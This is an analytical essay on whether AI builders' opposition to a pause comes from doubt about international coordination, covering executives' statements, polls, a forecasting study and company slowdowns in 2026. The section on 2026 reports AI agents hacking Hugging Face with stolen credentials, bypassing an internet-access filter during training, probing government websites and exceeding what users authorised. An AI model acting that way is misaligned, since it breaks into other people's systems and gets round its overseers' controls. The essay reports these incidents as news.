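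### What other builders say they would accept

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has come closest to passing the crux test. In March 2026 a group called StopTheRace.ai planned a protest outside the offices of major AI companies, asking each to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. The group left Google DeepMind off its route because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Hassabis had already informally agreed in principle to something like this. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new responsible scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments, stopped short of an explicit promise.

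Anthropic's hesitation to promise to stop if every other company does is informative, because a company that objects only to stopping alone has no obvious reason to refuse. There could still be innocent reasons. Its lawyers might dislike an open-ended pledge, and the promise does not specify who would verify that every other company had stopped. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mostly raise awareness.

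OpenAI's leaders have endorsed the option of slowing down without saying when they would use it. In *Built for broad benefit* (8 June 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki say they want an international organisation that could coordinate action such as "slowing frontier development when needed". In the same plan, they list an automated AI researcher as their first goal and expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.

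Alignment is a hard research problem, and builders believe they will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on it. If they are right, pausing too early would also stop the safety research, even if China complied fully. That would be a reason to delay a pause until automated researchers arrive, which is what many advocates most want to prevent.

OpenAI's rules also reflect fear of other American companies. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that the company changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. The US government could deal with this competition between American companies without China.

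In its June post, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic was more open to a pause than Amodei was in his November essay. The company said it wanted the world to have the option of a pause to let alignment research and society's institutions catch up. Fudan University describes the proposal as a coordination mechanism among leading labs, with strict limitations. A company can want the option without ever using it, but one that thought a pause bad under all circumstances would have little reason to want it.

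### What the staff letter asks for

The employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is less about a pause than its reception suggests. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They don't ask any company to stop or slow down now, or propose a date or threshold at which one would have to.

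*The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by thezvi, includes an explanation from Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, of how pacing differs from a pause. He compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Pacing, for him, means not strapping a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour, or at least being able to switch the engine off, and leaving the brakes connected. On this reading, nearly all the signatories want better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

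The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. That could cover anything from a short delay to a long halt, so two people who sign the same letter may disagree about a pause.

Signing suggests that the signatories think an agreement is possible, since people who thought otherwise wouldn't ask a government to build the tools for one. They seem to think work can make an agreement more feasible, while Amodei's "infeasible" sounds more like a description of a fixed fact about the world.

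### What the advocates ask for

Alexander complained in March 2026 that opponents of a pause kept arguing against a unilateral one, which almost nobody supported. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a pause that includes China and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone. He quotes several advocates to show that they share the first speaker's position. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the area, says it primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign. Yudkowsky writes that he wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that none would suffer for agreeing, rather than one country stopping alone and falling behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional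 pause first, followed by the US and China and then the rest of the world.

Several readers accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* he replied that good objections to a pause exist, and that he was complaining about how seldom the debate reaches them. Comparison with the 2023 debate helps explain his complaint, since some people already doubted then that a working pause would be good. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises the main disagreements at the time as whether a pause could work, whether it would be good if it did, and when to begin and end it.

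In the dialogue, Alexander's speaker promises to criticise anyone who really does demand a unilateral pause. Alexander later criticised people who hold that position, which he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, its supporters think a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, and that employees of such companies should quit, including those who work on safety. They also think a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China does not. He says this strategy is becoming more popular and objects that many of its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race goes on.

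Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, which covers everything aimed at a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else and in practice means making the companies in the race as careful as possible. He thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen. If every worried employee quits and every worried company stops, Plan C is left to people who aren't worried. He thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, arguing with him, found it absurd to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Habryka would also risk war to stop a foreign lab from building superintelligence, so he doesn't think a pause strictly requires other countries' consent.

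thezvi defends a moderate version of stopping unilaterally. He rejects the argument that doing something terrible is fine if someone else would do it anyway. He also says that he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences), and that at some point one has to weigh costs and benefits. He denies that there is any consensus for SURA and says that even a weak version, with some fallback, is a minority view. So there are people whose refusal to build has nothing to do with what China does, but PauseAI, StopTheRace.ai and Yudkowsky's book all ask for something mutual.

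### Pausing before the talks

The AI Futures Project takes a position between SURA and a pact that binds nobody until everyone signs. Eli Lifland replied to Amodei's November essay on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He says the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless, he says development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

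The negotiated outcome he has in mind is the group's Plan A or the stricter draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which he calls Plan S. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A would regulate chips. Factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centres that host them would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AIs would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs and prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either the US or China halt their work at any time. Alexander calls this arrangement "trustless" because neither side could defect even if it wanted to. He compares the paperwork to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax.

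Under Plan B, the fallback, the US would keep building AI no faster than it needed to while trying to slow China down by other means. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, an international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but the researchers have since written that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice.

If the talks fail, the US will have lost part of its lead. Lifland accepts this risk for a better chance of agreement, which makes sense if a pause of a few months gives up little of that lead and makes Beijing more willing to agree. If it gives up a lot, or if Beijing just uses the time to catch up, a conditional pact would be the better offer. He and Amodei could settle some of this by agreeing on how long the US can pause before China catches up.

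### A year or two, or many years

They disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. Amodei wrote in September that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and they used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to have AI speed up the research.

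This changes what each man needs from China. A slowdown within the US alone can give safety work about as much time as the US lead over China, so a deal with China is optional if the work needs less time than that and necessary if it needs more. If the lead is one year, someone who thinks the work needs nine months can get all of that time through domestic regulation, but someone who thinks it needs ten years would need a deal for the other nine.

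Amodei seldom mentions international coordination, and Lifland infers from this that he expects a domestic slowdown to be enough, though Amodei never says so outright. If Habryka is about right that the US lead is 6 to 12 months, even Amodei's year or two would be hard to fit inside it. Amodei could answer that export controls lengthen the lead. thezvi's doubt that China would push the frontier by itself also supports him. If Chinese labs mostly follow American ones, they would slow down when American labs do, and the US could pause for longer than its estimated lead.

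The measures that Amodei proposes would buy much less than a year, at least according to the AI Futures Project's model. His main tool against runaway self-improvement is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next ones, and a government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Researchers would carry on with the previous model in the meantime, so progress would slow without stopping. Lifland reports these median delays:

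| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for waiting periods of 60 to 90 days assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Those for 14 days, the period Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, assume that it stays in force throughout rapid AI-driven progress. The model also suggests that postponing a large pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has also done, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these numbers are middle estimates from one group's model, with wide ranges around them. But the actual delays would have to be several times longer for the initial waiting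 period to provide Amodei's year of delay. Otherwise, he would need the agency to extend the period a great deal, or other limits on the pace of progress to provide most of the delay.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow down. Amodei would have regulators block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks disputes over which models are safe enough are hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is still immature, though he agrees that the government should have the power to block models.

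If Amodei became convinced that alignment would take ten years, a domestic slowdown would no longer look sufficient, and he would have to choose between seeking a deal with China and keeping his parenthetical promise to stop. Lifland could drop most of Plan A if he became convinced that one year was enough for alignment.

### What each would do if rivals stopped, or never did

The table puts both halves of the crux test to each speaker.

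| Speaker | If every rival stops | If no rival ever will |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Has not said that he would stop | Build, at a slower pace |
| Hassabis | Stop, by informal agreement in principle | Build, as now |
| Altman and Pachocki | Slow down "when needed" | Build, as now |
| Alexander | Stop | Make the builders as careful as possible |
| Lifland | Stop | Build, as slowly as possible without losing to China |
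| Supporters of SURA | Stop | Stop |

Hassabis runs a frontier lab, while Alexander and Lifland want a global pause, yet the three give nearly the same answers about what to do if a global pause is achievable and what to do if it isn't. Beliefs about feasibility therefore explain their split well. They disagree about what to do now, while nobody knows whether a pause is achievable, and that depends on the chance of a deal and the downsides of trying for one. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 forum post, gives the same two answers, including "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", but expresses less certainty that a partial pause would be good.

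Beliefs about feasibility explain less of Amodei's position, because his second and third reasons would still apply after a deal. They explain nothing about the position of SURA's supporters, who answer "stop" to both questions. Yudkowsky would not start building if talks failed either, but feasibility affects whether he asks his own country to go first.

For some people, whether a pause is achievable depends on a future event. Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* is with Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and have advised US officials. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an AI accident that kills many people, after which Trump would meet Xi directly. He also says no technology exists today to confirm that China had stopped. Someone with his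 views should work on verification before the accident, which is also roughly what the staff letter asks for.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei has said he wishes there were more time. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* takes them at their word and asks why they do so little about it. They rarely mention it and insist that coordination could never happen, which the post calls "an awfully convenient belief". It urges them to sign a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

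The same post offers a more charitable explanation, which is that people dislike seriously discussing hypotheticals they think unlikely, and that an executive who calls for everyone to stop while continuing to build looks like a hypocrite. The post suggests a statement with an explicit condition, so that signing it would not commit anyone to stopping alone. A refusal to sign would then be easier to interpret.

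Self-interest could also push a company toward a pause. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger finds Anthropic's June statement hard to take seriously because a pause would conveniently stop its competitors' development while billions of dollars in revenue kept coming in. Since a commercial motive could explain either position, it shows little by itself. According to Infobae, the investor Jason Calacanis asked whether Anthropic was following a playbook for regulatory capture (getting the government to write rules that favour it) or whether its staff saw something others didn't. Infobae answers that both may be true.

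Advocates and sympathetic insiders also soften their views in public. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who talked to investors, politicians and people in AI safety about moratoriums, too often heard people reason that stopping progress toward AGI would be great but is infeasible, so they should argue publicly for something milder in order to be taken seriously. These people appear in the public record as supporters of moderate regulation, so counting public statements understates how many people would accept a pause. Their silence also makes a pause look less feasible than it is.

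Amodei's record is mixed evidence on whether his stated reasons explain his position. He has consistently rejected a pause, but his reasons have changed. He first argued that extra time would be useless, and later cited China, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely. Since his conclusion stayed the same when his reasons changed, it may not depend on them. However, he did change his mind about slowing down, and he did so publicly while his company was preparing to sell shares.

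Coxon told NBC that the problem was the institution, not the people in it. An executive may sincerely want everyone to stop and still lead a company that loses staff, customers and investors whenever it slows down. Knowing what the executive believes about Beijing would then be little help in predicting what the company will do.

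## What surveys and forecasts show about belief in a global pause

The public's answers about a pause are at least free of the pressure to satisfy investors or keep staff. American pollsters have asked about AI many times in 2026, but they have mostly asked how worried people are and how fast they want AI to develop, and seldom what they think other countries would do.

### How fast and how dangerous

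The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter were content with the pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

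People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want a pause, and their concern may have little to do with catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told reporters that his main concern was jobs, including his own.

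The share also varies between polls. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9–11 May, 71% said "too fast". In September, half of 1,502 registered voters said the same in a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, adds that these voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. A government that wanted to pause could probably find public support, but voters aren't putting much pressure on it.

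Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction differ even more:

- In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.
- In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
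- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

These polls came out within about a month of each other, so the wording probably explains most of the difference, since someone can be concerned about a threat they think is unlikely.

### A ban compared with what?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 and published the full wording in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026). One option was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than any that exists, until research has shown that stronger systems would be safe. Another was guardrails, meaning mandatory safety measures against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI escaping human control. The third was no regulation of AI systems at all. The pollsters offered these options two at a time:

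| Options offered | Ban | Guardrails | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | – | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | – | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | – | 13% |

Pause advocates can cite the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation, while builders can cite the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails, though both figures come from the same respondents on the same days. At least 42% of the sample therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not choose one over guardrails. None of the three options mentions another country, so doubts about China are unlikely to be the main reason. These voters may think guardrails would be enough, or that a ban would have too many downsides.

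A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that the most common preference was to slow it down. But most respondents also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The US could do both if China slowed down too, or if the US were already far ahead, but many Americans don't think it is. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that Americans were three times as likely to call China more advanced in AI as to call the US more advanced, though many weren't sure. Someone who wants to slow down, wants to beat China and thinks China is ahead would need China to slow down more than the US does.

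### When the price is falling behind China

Several pollsters have asked voters to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage risks, while two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll announced in Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), two-thirds of voters put safe usage ahead of competition with China.

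Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off more directly on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. More Republicans took this side than opposed it. Voters do care about the lead, since a majority of the firm's respondents a year earlier had supported keeping it and slowing China down.

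The argument that the US should build advanced AI before China does was already unpopular in September 2023, when AIPI commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that the pollsters worded the argument five ways and a majority rejected each version.

If these answers are sincere, much of the public would accept some restraint even without a deal with Beijing. But "careful development" and "stricter rules" are much milder than a pause. Goddard quotes the September Politico poll's finding that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Support seems to weaken as the restraint becomes more definite, though the questions are worded too differently to be sure.

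AIPI also asked voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and told them that opponents expect China to keep developing AI without restrictions. Even so, 55% supported shared standards and 26% opposed them, with Republicans in favour by 49% to 33%. But AIPI's wording of the supporters' argument included "coordinating with allies", so someone could support the proposal without expecting China to take part.

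The survey question closest to feasibility comes from a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, from 2024 or earlier. In it, 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI. Only 4% trusted the party a great deal.

Someone who distrusts Beijing may think an agreement is pointless, or may want one with strict inspections. Most supporters of a verified pause would presumably also say they don't trust China to comply, which is why they want it verified. To separate these two groups, the poll would have had to also ask whether inspectors could catch cheating.

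### Risk and support for a pause in the same people

The Politico poll asked the same people about both risk and a pause. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results and divides voters into right and left by their 2024 presidential vote.

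| | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development to mitigate risks | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue unabated | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |

Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% of the sample saw that risk but did not choose a pause. They are the members of the public most like a builder who worries about AI risk, but all of them could be among the 22% who didn't know what to do. Given these totals, the share who saw at least a moderate risk and wanted development to continue could be anywhere from zero to 31%.

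The party figures suggest that perceived risk matters a good deal to support for a pause. People on the left were 11 points more likely than people on the right to see at least a moderate risk, and 14 points more likely to want a pause. Differing beliefs about China would therefore probably explain little of the gap between the parties. Politico could check this by comparing pause support among left and right voters who gave the same answer on risk.

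### Searching for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI. The experiment took place in April and May 2023, with 22 participants in two equal groups. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

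Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had moved much toward the other. Existential catastrophe was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause one by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

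The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their risk estimates a lot. To measure a crux, the researchers needed to know how likely a person thought an event was and what their risk estimate would become if it did or didn't happen. In one of the institute's examples, someone who puts the risk at 25% gives an event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is 25%, as it should be, because a person who expected the news to lower their estimate should have lowered it already.

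Two people can expect the answer to a question to bring their views closer only if they disagree about what the answer is likely to be. If both give an event the same odds, learning whether it happens might narrow the gap between them or widen it, but they can't expect it to narrow the gap on average. Whether China would keep to a pause is a good question to use, because builders and advocates seem to disagree about it now.

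Of the questions that mattered to both groups, the one expected to narrow their disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities by 2030, such as an AI's ability to replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by only about 5%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from broader differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

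This experiment compared people whose risk estimates differed more than a hundredfold, so it doesn't test whether beliefs about feasibility divide people with similar estimates. It does show that different risk estimates can support the same policy response. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

It also shows a problem with matching people on their risk estimates. One of the main differences between the groups was how well they expected society to respond to dangerous AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the greater attention policymakers and the public had given the risk since GPT-4. Their estimates therefore already included a belief about feasibility. Suppose one person sees a 30% risk if building continues and 10% under a pause, and gives a pause an even chance of happening. Another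 sees a 20% risk if building continues and expects no pause. Both would report a 20% risk, although the first thinks continued building is more dangerous.

### What a direct test would look like

Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor any of the pollsters above tested whether, among people who see similar levels of risk, beliefs about feasibility predict support for a pause. Such a test would need people from both camps, including a random sample of staff at frontier developers. The 1,200 or so employees who signed the July petition are a self-selected group, so their number doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

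Each participant would first read about one specific pause, such as a two-year halt by the US and China to training runs above a set size, with inspections. They would then estimate the risk of catastrophe if building continues (R), if the pause holds (D) and if an attempt at it fails (F). They would also separately estimate the chance that all the necessary parties join and the chance that the pact then holds, which combine to give q. The researchers would match builders with advocates who gave a similar R.

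They would then ask whether the participant's own company or country should stop first, and whether it should sign a pact that binds nobody until everyone has joined. If the camps split over feasibility, both chances should predict the answer to the first question, but only the chance that the pact holds should matter much for the second. The study should also ask builders who think a pact would hold, but would not sign it, why they would refuse.

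The researchers could measure how much feasibility matters by asking builders how strongly they would support trying a pause if they shared the advocates' q. Suppose average support, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 30 among builders and 80 among advocates. If builders' support rises to 55 under the advocates' q, the difference in q explains half the gap. The researchers could do the same with D and F.

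Changing one belief at a time could miss something, however. Take a builder who puts R at 25%, D at 20%, F at 35% and q at 10%, and an advocate who agrees on R and F but puts D at 5% and q at 50%:

| The builder's beliefs | Risk if they try for a pause | Risk if they build |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 33.5% | 25% |
| With the advocate's q | 27.5% | 25% |
| With the advocate's D | 32% | 25% |
| With both | 20% | 25% |

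The two beliefs change the builder's decision only together. A study that tested only q (feasibility) or only D (the value of extra time) would wrongly conclude that the belief it tested didn't matter to this builder.

People might also give a low q because they already dislike a pause. To check for this, the researchers could show a random half of the participants new evidence about inspections and see whether their support changes along with their q. In a cruder version of this test, America's New Majority Project asked people to consider China becoming the world leader in AI, and the share who wanted America to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. But the group asked the same people the question twice, so some may have changed their answers only because they sensed what was expected.

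Forecasters could provide an outside check on one part of q, the chance that the US and China will sign an agreement by a given date. Anyone could score their predictions once that date passed. The chance that a signed pact would hold is harder to check, because nobody could score forecasts of it until a pact was signed.

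## What companies did in 2026 without an international agreement

No government or company signed an international pause agreement in 2026, so any company that slowed down had no assurance that its rivals would too. The year is therefore a rough natural test of the feasibility explanation. If doubt about coordination were the only reason builders kept going, none of them should have slowed down alone.

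Several companies slowed or stopped some of their AI work in 2026 without an international agreement. But a company that is ahead can give up part of its lead without falling behind, and a company may stop for reasons unrelated to long-term risk, for instance because its agents have just broken into another organization's servers. So it matters what triggered each slowdown, how long it lasted, what work the company continued, and who could verify the slowdown.

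### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

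Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

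Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to pressure from rivals and partly to capability thresholds that were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were ambiguous too. Some safeguards for later levels may also be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". An international agreement would not make the tests clearer, but it could ease the security problem, since companies bound by a credible regime would have less need to guard their models against one another.

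An appendix to the policy still sets out commitments meant to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Those recommendations ask developers of very capable models to make a strong case that the models are safe, and a developer that couldn't do so would presumably have to hold back. Anthropic therefore comes fairly close to saying that it would stop if the others did. But it decides for itself whether it is confident, and it can rewrite the policy at any time. It issued four more versions between April and July, and the July version still has the appendix.

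### A finished model kept from the public

Even as Anthropic dropped the promise, it was holding back its Mythos model. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer who distrusts the company, cites an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had done so from February to June, and that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". At the start of June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and had just added another 150 organisations.

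So Anthropic could be careful without a rule that required it. But a rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on that care.

Holding back a release also does little to slow research. The company loses sales but can still use the model to write code and run experiments, so AI can keep helping to build better AI out of public view, which is the process that worries pause advocates most.

### OpenAI's stops and restarts

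On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then paused some of the training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capability.

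Another pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the length of the pause was up to OpenAI.

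It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

These steps all followed an incident or a bad test result, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs long-term risk against competition. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has to worry about customers, lawyers and regulators, regardless of what its rivals are doing. Still, the fear of being overtaken did not stop OpenAI from interrupting its training.

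Fortune reported in August that METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety organisations, had published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack. The two organisations investigated the attack, but the dates when training stopped and restarted come from OpenAI.

Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

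### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

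Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved "for the indefinite future". The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it limited its own use of one model until it had done more tests. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. The staff moves could matter more than the delay, because a capabilities team that has lost its engineers would stay slower after January.

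Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, including two it had released three weeks before the announcement.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for capabilities research. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei suggests the waiting period may get longer. He compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

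He chose a 14-day wait for his company acting alone, but he wants Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on his company and its competitors. His view of the danger is the same in both cases. Some of the difference may be caution about an untried rule, but much of it is probably fear of rivals. Those rivals are mostly American, since Congress can't impose a waiting period on a laboratory in Beijing. Even with a law that binds all of them, he asks for a slowdown rather than a halt.

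### How much time these steps buy

Amodei defends the six-week delay by comparing it with the gaps between companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. METR's work inside Anthropic gives him some support. ABC News reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks of progress then. The same estimate means that Anthropic could slow down considerably and still move faster than it did in 2025.

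However, Lifland reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic would therefore recover about 95% of the six-week (42-day) delay by continuing its other research.

Both assessments could be right. The next Claude might reach customers six weeks late, which would hurt Anthropic against OpenAI, while the research that leads to automated AI scientists was barely delayed. Anthropic would then lose a meaningful amount of business and gain very little extra time to make AI safe. That would discourage anyone who hopes companies will slow down voluntarily, since a company will only give up so much of its lead.

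The waiting periods work better in the model because they affect research directly. A 14-day rule kept throughout delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day rule delays it by about two months. Both rules delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by roughly twice as long, presumably because delaying the use of each model also delays its contribution to building the next one.

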